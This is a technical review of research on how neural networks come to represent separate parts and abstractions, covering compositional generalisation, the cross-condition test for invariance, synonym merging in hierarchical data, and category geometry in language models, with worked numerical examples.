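| Red circle | 10/21 | 1/21 | 10/21 | 1 |
| Blue circle (not in training) | 10/21 | −4/21 | 0 | 6/21 |

The squares of these weights add up to about 1.1. Using only shape would take weights of −1 and 1, whose squares add up to 2, so gradient descent tends toward the solution that uses more features.

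The output for the blue circle is only about 0.29. Almost half of the red circle's output comes from a feature that blue circles lack, and blue counts slightly against "circle" because every blue shape in training was a square. The answer is still on the correct side of zero, but a little noise could reverse it. If we make the combination features stronger, the output moves closer to zero, until the network does no better than chance.

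### Early tests found no benefit

Many researchers expected disentangled representations to produce compositional generalisation. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, using networks that compress and then reconstruct images. The networks varied widely in how well they separated factors such as shape, size and position.

In an easy test, the researchers divided the images into 243 groups and left one out of training, which contained ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in the bottom right corner. In a harder test, they left out every square on the right side of the image. The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. All the networks passed the easy test and failed the harder one, however disentangled their representations were.

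A network given the true factors directly also failed the harder test, so finding the parts wasn't the only difficulty. When networks failed, entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a shape they had already seen there.

Montero and colleagues concluded that the networks passed the easy test because the missing images resembled ones they had seen. They suggested two explanations for the failures. Separate parts might be necessary but useless without a mechanism for combining them, or rich enough training data might make separate parts unnecessary. Later work has made both ideas more precise, although *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

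### Some tasks carry over and others don't

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) develops a general theory of readouts like the one in our example. The theory covers kernel models, in which the features stay fixed and training adjusts only a linear readout. It assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

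Under this assumption, they prove that the model's output for a new input is a sum of terms, one for each part of the input and one for each combination of those parts that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. If the input is a new pair of parts, the sum contains only the terms for the separate parts. A model can therefore fit any training data and still be unable to extend some tasks to new pairs.

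| Task with two items | Can it extend to new pairs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add their values | Yes | Each item contributes its own value |
| Say which ranks higher | Yes | The answer depends on the difference between two ranks |
| Multiply their values | No | One item's contribution depends on the other |
| Say whether they belong to the same group | No | One item's contribution depends on the other |

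For example, suppose the correct output is +1 for red squares and blue circles, and −1 for blue squares and red circles. In training, changing a square from red to blue lowers the output by 2. An additive readout applies the same change to circles, so it outputs −3 for a blue circle instead of +1.

Even when the right sum exists, training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this can happen, and both appear in our table of weights. The first is memorisation leak, in which the readout relies partly on features for whole combinations, which are absent when the combination is new. In one of their addition tasks, the items have values from −4 to 4, and training includes only pairs in which at least one value comes from a chosen set. If the values in this set average zero, the model's answer for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

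m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values in the chosen set, and S is each single part's share of the representation's strength. S is 1/2 without combination features and 1/3 in our example with them. If S is 0.4 and the set contains only 0, then m is 2/3, and the model's answer for 3 + 4 is about 4.7. If the set is instead −1, 0 and 1, the answer rises to 6. More layers of random weights make the combination features stronger, and in the limit of infinite depth the model becomes a lookup table.

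In the other failure, shortcut bias, the readout relies on something that only correlates with the right answer. Suppose a cue tells the network whether to respond to colour or to shape. Red and circle mean "left", and blue and square mean "right".

| Cue | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to colour | Left | Right | Left | Right |
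| Respond to shape | Right | Right | Left | Left |

A network can get four of the six training cases right by ignoring the picture and answering "left" to the colour cue and "right" to the shape cue. It can memorise the other two. For blue circles, this shortcut gives the wrong answer under both cues.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on combinations of small images. The networks' answers to new sums were too small. In a version of the cue task with more feature values and a similar gap in the training data, their accuracy was below chance, though it was above chance with smaller gaps.

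The theory's exact predictions are less reliable. The convolutional networks' features changed during training, and their errors didn't follow the formula precisely. Among 1,800 disentangled models from Locatello and colleagues' experiments, a larger S didn't go with smaller errors on addition, although the theory predicts that it should.

Training that changes the features can also overcome the limits on tasks. Networks that started from very small weights learned to determine whether two items belong to the same group, even for new pairs. Individual units came to respond the same way to all items in a group, so what the network learned about one item carried over to the others.

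### Giving the parts the form of the output

Lippl and Stachenfeld's readouts produce a single number, whereas a network that draws an image must produce many pixels and has more opportunities to mix the parts along the way. Liang and colleagues examined this mixing in the networks described earlier, which received a blob's horizontal and vertical positions separately but drew several blobs when given new combinations.

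The training images included every horizontal and every vertical position, but no blobs near the centre. When asked for a blob there, a network roughly superimposed training images with the right horizontal position on others with the right vertical position. It used each coordinate separately, but only to retrieve memorised images.

Liang and colleagues also measured how separate the coordinates stayed from layer to layer. They compared the change in activity when the blob moves sideways with the change when it moves up or down. These changes became less perpendicular in later layers, so a factored input didn't guarantee factored processing.

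One of the two remedies they found changes the architecture so that each coordinate value gets its own image-sized grid of weights, and adds a penalty that favours simple grids. The grids turned into stripes, and the network could draw blobs at new positions.

The other remedy is to add training images that show one coordinate as a vertical stripe or the other as a horizontal stripe. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross when it received both coordinates. Adding some images of blobs taught it to keep only the point where the stripes meet. If each stripe has brightness 1, the crossing has brightness 2, so a later layer could isolate the crossing by subtracting 1 from every pixel and setting negative values to zero.

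The stripes also greatly reduced the data the networks needed. For networks trained on blobs alone, the number of images needed to reach 90% accuracy on an image N pixels wide grew roughly as N³. With stripes, it grew roughly as N. Doubling the width therefore requires about eight times as many images without stripes and about twice as many with them.

Liang and colleagues conclude that a network should represent the separate parts in the same form as its output, here pixels. Their evidence comes from a simple artificial task. Some of the benefit of the stripes may also come from extra information, since they show each coordinate on its own and the blobs never do.

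### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether rich training data enables networks to handle new combinations. They trained image classifiers to report two properties, such as an object's colour and shape, and controlled how many combinations of these appeared in the training images. The labels specified both properties, so the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem didn't arise.

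The networks were trained on six of the nine combinations of two properties, each with three values. They classified familiar combinations almost perfectly but often failed on the other three. For example, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% on new combinations of digit and colour. Accuracy usually fell much less for one property than for the other.

The networks still did much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, even when given up to four times as many images of the familiar combinations. This test was especially hard because each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can identify the shape from the colour, and more images of the same kind can't reveal the mistake.

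Training on more of the possible combinations helped much more, and it changed the representations too. The figures below are approximate.

| Share of combinations in training | Representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Doesn't reliably encode either property | Near chance |
| 25% to 75% | A probe can read both properties, but they don't yet combine additively | 60% to 80% |
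| Above 75% | Close to a sum of one vector for each property, in nearly perpendicular directions | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the networks still made many mistakes on new combinations even though the information was fully readable, so readability isn't enough for generalisation here either. The results also count against the idea that rich data make factoring unnecessary, because the networks that generalised best were the most factored. They don't show that factoring caused the better generalisation, since greater variety in the data could have produced both.

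Uselis and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can be learned from very few examples if the representation is ideally factored. Suppose there are 20 colours and 20 shapes, and each combination's representation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. If these vectors are as independent as possible, a linear readout trained on two combinations per value, or 40 of the 400, can be correct on all the others. But networks trained from scratch became strongly factored only after seeing more than 75% of the combinations, which would be over 300 here. So 40 examples are enough only if something else has already produced the factored representation.

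Pretraining provides part of the ability to handle new combinations. When trained on two combinations per value, readouts on CLIP or DINOv2 exceeded 90% accuracy for some properties on every dataset, but did worse on other properties. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. Readouts on both models still improved when their training data included more combinations.

### When factoring is necessary

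In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) ask what a representation must look like if a network does handle new combinations. They keep the representation fixed and train a linear readout on different subsets of the combinations. They require the readout to be correct on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset it trained on, which they call stability.

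For properties with two values and the usual classification loss, they prove that the representation must then be a sum of vectors, one for each property, and that changes in different properties must be perpendicular. The converse also holds in this setting.

With two colours and two shapes, a permitted subset is any three of the four combinations, as in our example. The theorem requires the four points to form a rectangle. We can see why by placing them at the corners of a slanted parallelogram instead.

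| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Circle | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

These points are sums of a colour vector and a shape vector, and their height alone separates squares from circles. Suppose the training data leave out the blue square. Gradient descent tends toward the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. The closest points from different classes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the boundary runs halfway between them, along x + y = 1, and the blue square at (2, 0) falls on the circles' side. If we move the circles to (0, 1) and (2, 1), the points form a rectangle and the boundary becomes horizontal, with the blue square on the correct side.

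The proof needs the stability requirement because correct answers alone don't require perfect factoring. Our readout with combination features gave the correct answer for the blue circle, and by symmetry it would do so for whichever combination was missing, but its representation isn't a sum of colour and shape vectors. It violates only stability, because its confidence in a combination is lower when that combination is missing from training.

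Uselis and colleagues then measured how close pretrained models come to the required form. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, a sum of one vector per property explained about 40% to 60% of the variance relevant to those properties. Directions for different properties had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models closer to the factored form were also more accurate on new combinations. But this is a correlation between models, and better training could improve both factoring and accuracy.

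These results also concern new combinations of properties within one object. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes these from new combinations of objects, which researchers have studied much less. A pretrained model that encodes which patches belong to the same object won't necessarily handle an unfamiliar set of objects.

In general, factoring is neither necessary nor sufficient for handling new combinations. Networks without it can succeed when the missing combinations resemble ones seen in training, as they did in Montero and colleagues' easy test. Factoring is necessary when a linear readout must be equally confident about every combination after training on only some of them. It is sufficient when the correct answer is a sum over the parts and neither the readout nor the layers before it can rely on memorised combinations.

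## What counts as abstraction in a network, and how does it appear during training?

Researchers call a network's representation abstract if it has invariance, coarse-graining or hierarchy, which are quite different properties. Training can produce all three, but most experiments measure them only after training ends, so we know more about when they appear than about how.

| Property | Example | Test |
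|---|---|---|
| Invariance: the network encodes a variable in the same way whatever else varies | The step from square to circle has the same direction for red shapes as for blue ones | Fit a decoder for shape on red shapes and try it on blue ones |
| Coarse-graining: the network merges details that don't matter to the task | Two ways of drawing the same ear produce the same activity | Swap one drawing for the other and measure how much the activity changes |
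| Hierarchy: the network builds general categories over specific ones | Robins and eagles are birds, and birds and fish are animals | Compare the directions that separate broad categories with those that separate their members |

A network can encode a feature invariantly without merging any inputs. If its activity for the four coloured shapes forms a rectangle, it encodes both shape and colour invariantly and keeps all four distinct. If it merges the red square with the blue square, and the red circle with the blue circle, it still encodes shape invariantly but loses colour.

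### Reading a variable in unfamiliar conditions

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual test for invariance, the cross-condition test, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They fitted a linear decoder for a variable in some conditions and tested it in others. An ordinary decoding test also uses held-out measurements, but from the same conditions used to fit the decoder.

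The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a network has four neurons, and each responds to just one of the four coloured shapes. A decoder fitted to all four shapes can classify every shape correctly by giving the two circle neurons a weight of +1 and the two square neurons a weight of −1. A decoder fitted only to red shapes gives the blue neurons no weight, because they don't respond to red shapes. It therefore outputs 0 for both blue shapes and does no better than chance on them.

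Bernardi and colleagues also use a parallelism score, which is the cosine of the angle between the step from square to circle in red and the same step in blue. The score is 0 for the four neurons, 1 for a rectangle, and 1/2 for the earlier representation with features for colour, shape and each combination. In that last representation, a decoder fitted to red shapes classifies the blue ones correctly, but with half the margin it has on the red ones.

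Even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee success on the cross-condition test. The slanted parallelogram from the previous section scores 1 because its opposite sides are parallel, but a decoder fitted to its red shapes classifies the blue square as a circle. Parallelism is also a weaker property than factoring as Shai and colleagues define it, because factoring requires the directions for different variables to be perpendicular.

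Bernardi and colleagues developed the test to study monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The experimenters occasionally switched between two contexts without any signal, and each switch changed the correct responses and rewards. Four images in two contexts make eight kinds of trial, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways.

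Just before the next image appeared, a decoder could read most of the 35 divisions from neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, but very few of the divisions passed the cross-condition test. The context and the reward value of the previous trial passed in all three areas. After the image appeared, a decoder could still read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on the cross-condition test there fell to chance.

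Performance on the cross-condition test for context was also 7 to 11 percentage points lower when the monkeys made mistakes. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but its measurements were much noisier. The difference in significance is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of invariance than it seems.

Bernardi and colleagues then trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. The eight digits can also be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. A decoder could read all 35 divisions from the last hidden layer, but only the two that the network had learned to report passed the cross-condition test. Training on two tasks was therefore enough to produce some invariance, which the researchers measured after training.

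### How many tasks a network needs

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) systematically varied the number of tasks. Their data have five continuous hidden variables. One network scrambles the five values into activity spread over about 190 dimensions. The main network receives this activity and answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden variables. Each question divides the space of possible values with a flat, randomly oriented boundary.

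Johnston and Fusi fitted decoders in one half of this space and tested them in the other. One decoder answered a new yes-or-no question, and another estimated the value of a hidden variable, which is harder. The table shows how many training questions the main network needed for these decoders to do well.

| Training questions | New question answered with over 90% accuracy | Over 80% of a variable's variance explained |
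|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Yes and no not equally common | 9 | 9 |
| Each example answers only one question | 11 | 14 |
| Each question covers only part of the space | 14 | 14 |

With only one question, the network's activity collapsed onto a line that represented little besides the answer. This is coarse-graining without an invariant code for the five variables. When there were more questions, the network had to keep more information. It could even recover the variables' values, although it received only yes-or-no labels, because enough boundaries in different directions determine a point's position.

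Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. The correct answers to many such questions vary mostly along five dimensions, because they all depend on the same five variables in a simple way. Training strengthens those five dimensions, and the network can use them for every question.

Training on many tasks does not by itself produce abstraction. In another experiment, Johnston and Fusi divided the range of each of the five hidden variables in two, giving 2⁵ = 32 blocks. For each question, they assigned "yes" or "no" to each block at random. The answers to different questions are nearly unrelated, so representing the answers to 15 questions takes roughly 15 dimensions. Networks trained only on these random questions did not recover the hidden variables. But networks trained on 15 ordinary questions stayed strongly invariant even when they also had to answer more than 45 random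 ones.

This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which favours the true hidden variables only if the tasks tend to be simple functions of them. Johnston and Fusi measured invariance only after training, so the table shows how varied the tasks must be for invariance to appear, but not how long that takes.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) extends the result to recurrent networks. It reports that decoders fitted to three quadrants of the space explained 96% of the variance in the fourth, compared with 97% in an ordinary test.

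*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proves that the best solutions are invariant in a simple case. The network has one hidden layer and is trained to output the hidden variables themselves, with a small penalty for large weights. If the inputs are unrelated to one another, or already resemble the outputs to some degree, every solution that minimizes the total loss has a parallelism score of 1. These solutions also map all inputs with the same labels to the same point, so their representations are coarse-grained as well as invariant.

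The proof covers only the best solutions and does not show that training reaches them. In simulations, however, Wang and colleagues found that the score approached 1 during training.

### Invariance can rise and then fall

The most detailed theory of how invariance develops comes from Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?* They study a linear network that receives coloured shapes. The parallelism score for shape depends on the strengths of two patterns in the hidden layer. One pattern separates squares from circles. The other, the combination pattern, separates red squares and blue circles from the other two shapes. If ν is the strength of the combination pattern divided by the strength of the shape pattern, then

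parallelism = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

We can apply Saxe and colleagues' equations to the earlier example, in which four properties depend on colour, four on shape and a ninth on the combination. The equations give the strengths of the shape and combination patterns at each stage of training.

| Time | Strength of shape | Strength of combination | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
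| 1.04τ | 2 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| 3.45τ | 4 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| End | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The score rises almost to 1 while the network has learned shape but not yet the combination, and then falls again.

Yang and colleagues prove that such an overshoot occurs in a slightly different model, where the output layer is always the best one for the current hidden layer. They assume that shape outweighs the combination in the inputs and targets taken together. Their formula for the final score is

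final parallelism = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and the targets. In our example, νₓ is 1 because the inputs are unrelated, and ν_y is 1/16 because this formula uses squared strengths. The result is again 0.6.

Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and keep the network near it for longer. A researcher who stopped training at that stage would find almost perfect invariance and might take it for the final state. More layers raise the final score if the targets are more invariant than the inputs. In our example, the final score would be 0.80 with four hidden layers, and adding more layers could never raise it above the targets' score of 0.88.

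Yang and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks that break many of the theory's assumptions. The score of a convolutional network trained on images of coloured objects didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. In small residual networks, larger initial weights lowered the peak and more layers raised the final score. These experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions but not its exact formulas.

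In a linear network, targets without a combination pattern guarantee a final score of 1. In a ReLU network, in the symmetric case that Yang and colleagues solve, such targets lead to a score of 1 only if the combination pattern in the inputs is no stronger than the shape pattern. Wang and colleagues' proof needs a similar condition. So whether a ReLU network becomes invariant depends on the form of its inputs as well as on the task.

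Yang and colleagues also prove that the ReLU and a smoother alternative can't increase a positive parallelism score, and usually reduce it. This result led them to experiment on Gemma 4, a trained language model. They measured the step from an English word to its translation for 18 sets of word pairs. When they removed the nonlinear operation just before the measured activity, passing its input through unchanged, the parallelism score rose for all 18 sets. Probes' accuracy on unfamiliar words rose by about one percentage point on average. A network may therefore hold a more invariant code just before a nonlinear operation than just after it.

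### Merging synonyms

To study coarse-graining, we need data in which we know exactly which details don't matter. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues constructed such data with the Random Hierarchy Model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Their method starts with a class, such as "dog", and expands it into a few high-level features, such as a head and a body. Each of these expands into lower-level features, and so on down to the network's input symbols. Each expansion has several interchangeable versions, called synonyms, and the network has to predict the class from the input symbols.

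One of their cases has eight classes and three levels of expansion. Each class or feature can expand into a pair of features in eight ways. An input is therefore eight symbols long. Producing it takes one choice at the top level, two at the next and four at the bottom, so each class has 8⁷ versions. Together, the eight classes have 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

A network that had to memorise these inputs would need to see a large share of them. Networks with only two layers did need a number of examples roughly proportional to the total. Deep networks needed far fewer:

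number of examples ≈ n × mᴸ

n is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms for each feature, and L the number of levels. In this case, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or about one in 4,000 inputs.

To test whether the networks had merged the synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced pairs of symbols in an input with synonymous pairs. They measured how much a layer's activity changed and divided this by the typical difference between two unrelated inputs. A ratio near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's activity about as much as switching to an unrelated input, and 0 means that it changes nothing. The ratio fell toward 0 at about the number of training examples the network needed to learn to classify new inputs.

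The formula comes from a counting argument. Two synonyms stand for the same higher-level feature, so with unlimited data they would appear equally often in each class. Pairs that aren't synonyms usually differ in how often they appear in each class, and a network can use this difference to tell them apart. If v is the number of possible symbols, and P is the number of training examples, then

size of the real differences ≈ √(mv / mᴸ)

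size of the random error ≈ √(nmv / P)

With eight symbols, the real differences are about 35% of the average frequency. With 1,024 examples, the random error is about 71%, twice the size of the differences the network needs to detect. The two are equal at 4,096 examples.

Cagnetta and colleagues show how gradient descent can use these frequencies in a simplified network that receives only one pair of symbols from each input. All pairs start with the same weights. The first update changes each pair's weights according to how often that pair appears with each class. With enough data, synonyms have nearly the same frequencies, so they get nearly the same update and the network represents them almost identically.

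When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the relationship between individual pairs and classes, even deep networks trained on more than 90% of the possible inputs learned almost nothing, except in the simplest cases. The data still had the same levels and synonyms, so hierarchical structure alone isn't enough for coarse-graining. The network also needs a statistical clue, visible in a small piece of the input, about which details it can merge.

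In the three-level case, networks learned to merge the synonyms at all levels with about the same number of examples. The formula suggests that this is because a network that had merged the lowest-level synonyms would have only a two-level problem left, which takes 8 × 8² = 512 examples, and it would already have 4,096. The levels do appear in order across the network's layers, however, with later layers merging larger pieces of the input.

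These experiments compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show the order in which a single network merges synonyms during training. The analysis of the simplified network comes closer to describing training, but it covers only one update and the lowest level.

### Local rules before global ones

Diffusion models learn to generate data by removing noise, and they don't need class labels. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied how these models learn hierarchical data of the same kind. A model can find synonyms from context, because two pairs of symbols that appear in similar surroundings probably stand for the same feature. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words near it, relies on the same clue.

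Favero and colleagues found that the amount of data the models needed to learn the rules matches what this kind of grouping requires. Higher-level features depend on longer contexts and took more data to learn. A model trained on an intermediate amount of data therefore produces samples whose small pieces make sense but don't fit together.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which includes a longer account of this work, adds evidence from training on natural data. It predicts that the length over which a model's output stays coherent grows with both training time and the amount of data, and reports that diffusion models trained on web text and photographs confirmed this. Here researchers did observe the process as it happened, but mostly through the models' output. Coherent output suggests that a model has learned a rule, but doesn't show that its activity has merged the synonyms.

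### Categories in a language model

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Kiho Park and colleagues examined the unembedding, the table of vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token. They reported that the vector for a category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for two of its subcategories, such as "bird" and "mammal".

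This arrangement would help the model. If the two directions are perpendicular, moving the activity from "mammal" toward "bird" changes the kind of animal without changing how likely the word is to be an animal.

However, how researchers obtain the vectors for the categories matters. Suppose a model gives "robin", "eagle", "trout" and "salmon" four perpendicular vectors of equal length, so it represents no similarity between any of them. If we define "animal" as the average of all four vectors and "bird" as the average of the first two, we get

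animal = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

bird − animal = (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4)

These are perpendicular, even though the model has no concept of a bird. We would get the same result for a meaningless category containing "robin" and "trout". A fair test therefore needs to compare real categories with arbitrary ones.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different explanation, which doesn't require exactly perpendicular directions. It attributes the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another. For example, suppose the four words have these similarities, based on the company they keep:

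| | Robin | Eagle | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eagle | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trout | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Salmon | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The split between birds and fish has a strength of 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The split between robin and eagle has a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, as does the meaningless split that puts robin and trout on one side and eagle and salmon on the other. The first principal component after the average therefore separates birds from fish, and later ones separate the members of each group. This calculation distinguishes a real category from an arbitrary one, which the averages above do not.

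*Hierarchical Concept Geometry* tests the prediction on groups of words from WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories. It finds that in word2vec, the first principal components separate broad categories and later components separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in the representations of large language models.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Kiho Park and colleagues' evidence covers only the unembedding and single-token concepts. This leaves out relations such as the one between Babe Ruth and baseball players, which the 2026 paper studies in the layers between a model's input and output.

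The principal components are ordered by strength, which doesn't by itself show when a model learned each category. Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that broad categories appear before narrow ones, whereas the diffusion models learned small pieces before large ones. Both can hold because they involve different kinds of hierarchy. The theory concerns categories, such as a bird being a kind of animal, and the diffusion result concerns parts, such as a head being a piece of a dog. A network that learns strong patterns first would produce both orders. The distinction between birds and fish is a strong pattern because it affects many of a word's neighbours, and in the Random Hierarchy Model the strongest patterns link symbols that are close together.

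## Would a bias toward parts explain abstraction?

A bias toward parts could explain invariance, one kind of abstraction, quite directly. It explains less well why a network would represent what several parts have in common, because that requires extra assumptions. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a bias toward parts leads to abstraction, and other mechanisms could produce the same abstractions.

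### What Simplex has claimed

The most explicit public statement is the summary of a talk, *The shape of beliefs and abstraction in neural networks* (Riechers, 2026). It lists several results about next-token prediction. One is that networks have an inductive bias to factor their world into approximately independent parts. Another is that "shared parts among distinct components induce abstraction", where a component is what we have called a scenario. The summary doesn't derive either result from the other. It also reports that these insights helped the group find and steer abstractions in language models, but gives no data.

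Other work from Simplex is more cautious. Shai and colleagues argue for a bias toward parts but make no claim about abstraction. In an online comment, Shai suggested that future work could study abstraction using two hidden Markov models with similar hidden structure. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai expect that when sources of text overlap, a network will infer both which source it is reading and which group of similar sources it is reading from. They add that it isn't yet obvious what "overlap" should mean beyond the simplest cases.

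The full argument therefore has to be reconstructed. One version has four steps:

1. Early in training, networks favour separate representations of parts.
2. A network that gives a part its own directions encodes it in the same way whatever the other parts do.
3. Parts with a common cause are independent only once that cause is known, so keeping them separate pushes the network to represent the cause.
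4. The factored form that a network learns first is a simplified description, which training later refines.

There is fairly good evidence that small transformers go through an early factored stage, but a network that simply learns strong patterns first could go through the same stage. The other steps need closer examination.

### From separate parts to invariance

Invariance follows almost by definition from representing parts separately, but it does distinguish the factored form from the joint one. A joint belief about the two machines behind the wall can fail the cross-condition test for the same reason as the four neurons that each respond to one coloured shape. If a decoder for the first machine is fitted while the second is certainly off, it can rely on the entry for "only the first is on", which is zero whenever the second is on. In the factored form, the belief about the first machine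 keeps the same direction, so the decoder still works when the second is on.

Shai and colleagues fitted their probes to contexts of every kind, so their results don't include this test. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) offers some evidence. It describes abstractions in a transformer that show "contextual independence", a property that resembles invariance, and reports that manipulating them changes the network's decisions. But the abstractions mirror the compositional structure of the dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the network needed a bias toward parts to learn them.

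Riechers's claim about shared parts would extend invariance from parts to scenarios. Suppose the same clicking machine is behind the wall in two scenarios, and the observer sees only a lamp. In one scenario, a normal lamp lights in the minutes when the machine clicks. In the other, an inverted lamp lights in the minutes when it doesn't.

Two lamps and two machine states make four combinations, so the full belief needs three numbers. A network could keep separate entries for the machine under each lamp. A decoder for "the machine is on" that was fitted under the normal lamp would then fail under the inverted one. Alternatively, the network could treat the choice of lamp as one more part. It would store one number for the lamp and one for the machine, and the decoder would work under both lamps. This second form is abstract in a useful sense, because it represents the machine regardless of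 how the lamp indicates its state.

The more compact form, which stores separate beliefs about the lamp and the machine, loses information at first. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be normal or inverted, the machine is equally likely to start in either state, and the first minute is dark. If the lamp is normal, the machine was silent and is now on with probability 2/3. If the lamp is inverted, the machine clicked and is now off. The lamp is therefore normal with probability 3/4, and the machine is on with probability 1/2. Storing only these two numbers loses the fact that the machine can be on only if the lamp is normal. A predictor that treats the lamp and the machine as independent gives another dark minute a probability of 0.625 instead of the correct 0.5.

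This drawback soon disappears. The machine never clicks twice in a row, so two dark minutes in a row rule out the inverted lamp, and two lit minutes in a row rule out the normal one. After that, a single belief about the machine is enough. With ten kinds of lamp, the shared form saves more numbers, since it needs 10 and separate entries need 19. A bias toward parts would favour the shared form even while the scenario is uncertain, so it could plausibly produce the kind of abstraction Riechers describes.

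Ray and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences, each generated by one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both processes use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals which one is active. The belief, a probability for each of the six hidden states, varies in five dimensions. A linear map from the activity after the third layer explained about 98.5% of the variance in this belief on new contexts, compared with about 45% for an untrained network.

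The next-token probabilities vary in only two dimensions here, so the network stored distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. The earlier experiments with a single Mess3 process couldn't show this.

The result is mildly discouraging for the idea that networks share parts, though. A network that treated the choice of process as one more part could have used three dimensions, one for the process and two for a shared belief about its state. The close fit to all five dimensions suggests that the trained network kept a separate belief for each process. But the two processes had different settings, so sharing a belief would have made the network somewhat less accurate. Ray and colleagues also don't report how well the three-dimensional form would have scored, or whether the network went through a shared stage earlier in training.

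### From separate parts to a shared cause

Keeping parts separate doesn't create a higher level of description. A network could track twenty factory machines in twenty perpendicular directions without representing whether the factory is busy. To form a more general concept, it must also represent something the parts have in common.

John Wentworth and David Lorell define a natural latent as a variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately. First, once we know the variable, knowing some of the observations doesn't help us predict the rest. Second, we can recover the variable from any of several separate portions of the observations.

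The bias of a die is a simple example. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing about the next roll from the previous one. We can also estimate the bias quite precisely from any thousand rolls. The result of the first roll doesn't meet both conditions, because we can't infer it from the other rolls. The two conditions therefore select only information that the rolls have in common.

Rolls of a biased die also give the argument from parts its best support. Suppose a network stores a summary that makes two large batches of rolls independent. If the summary left the bias uncertain, the first batch would still reveal the bias and so help predict the second, which means the batches wouldn't be independent. Any summary that makes them independent must therefore contain the bias.

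A shared cause can also make a description much shorter. The twenty machines in the factory form 190 pairs, and the machines in every pair tend to be on together. Whether the day is busy or quiet accounts for all 190 correlations. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a post on constructing models of the world deliberately, uses similar reasoning. Its method is to find the most compact description of a set of variables that loses no information, moving any information that two variables share into a separate variable. The post starts by assuming that there is no synergistic information, which is information that variables carry only in combination. For example, you can't tell whether two coins match by looking at only one of them.

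However, a factored network can't correct its beliefs just by adding a direction for the shared cause. Even with a separate belief that the day is busy, while the kind of day is unknown, multiplying its beliefs about two machines still gives a probability of 0.25 that both are on, not the correct 0.41. To get 0.41, it has to represent how likely each machine is to be on under each kind of day. For twenty machines with their own changing states, that can take 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 numbers, compared with 21 for the simple factored form with one extra direction.

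One reply, suggested by the natural latent conditions, is that the network rarely has to keep both possibilities open if the evidence soon reveals the kind of day. Someone who saw only ten of the machines and went by the majority would misjudge the kind of day less than once in 1,000 days. Once the kind of day is known, the beliefs about the machines are independent and 21 numbers are enough. Adding a shared cause as one more part therefore works well when many parts reveal the cause, but poorly when the evidence leaves it uncertain.

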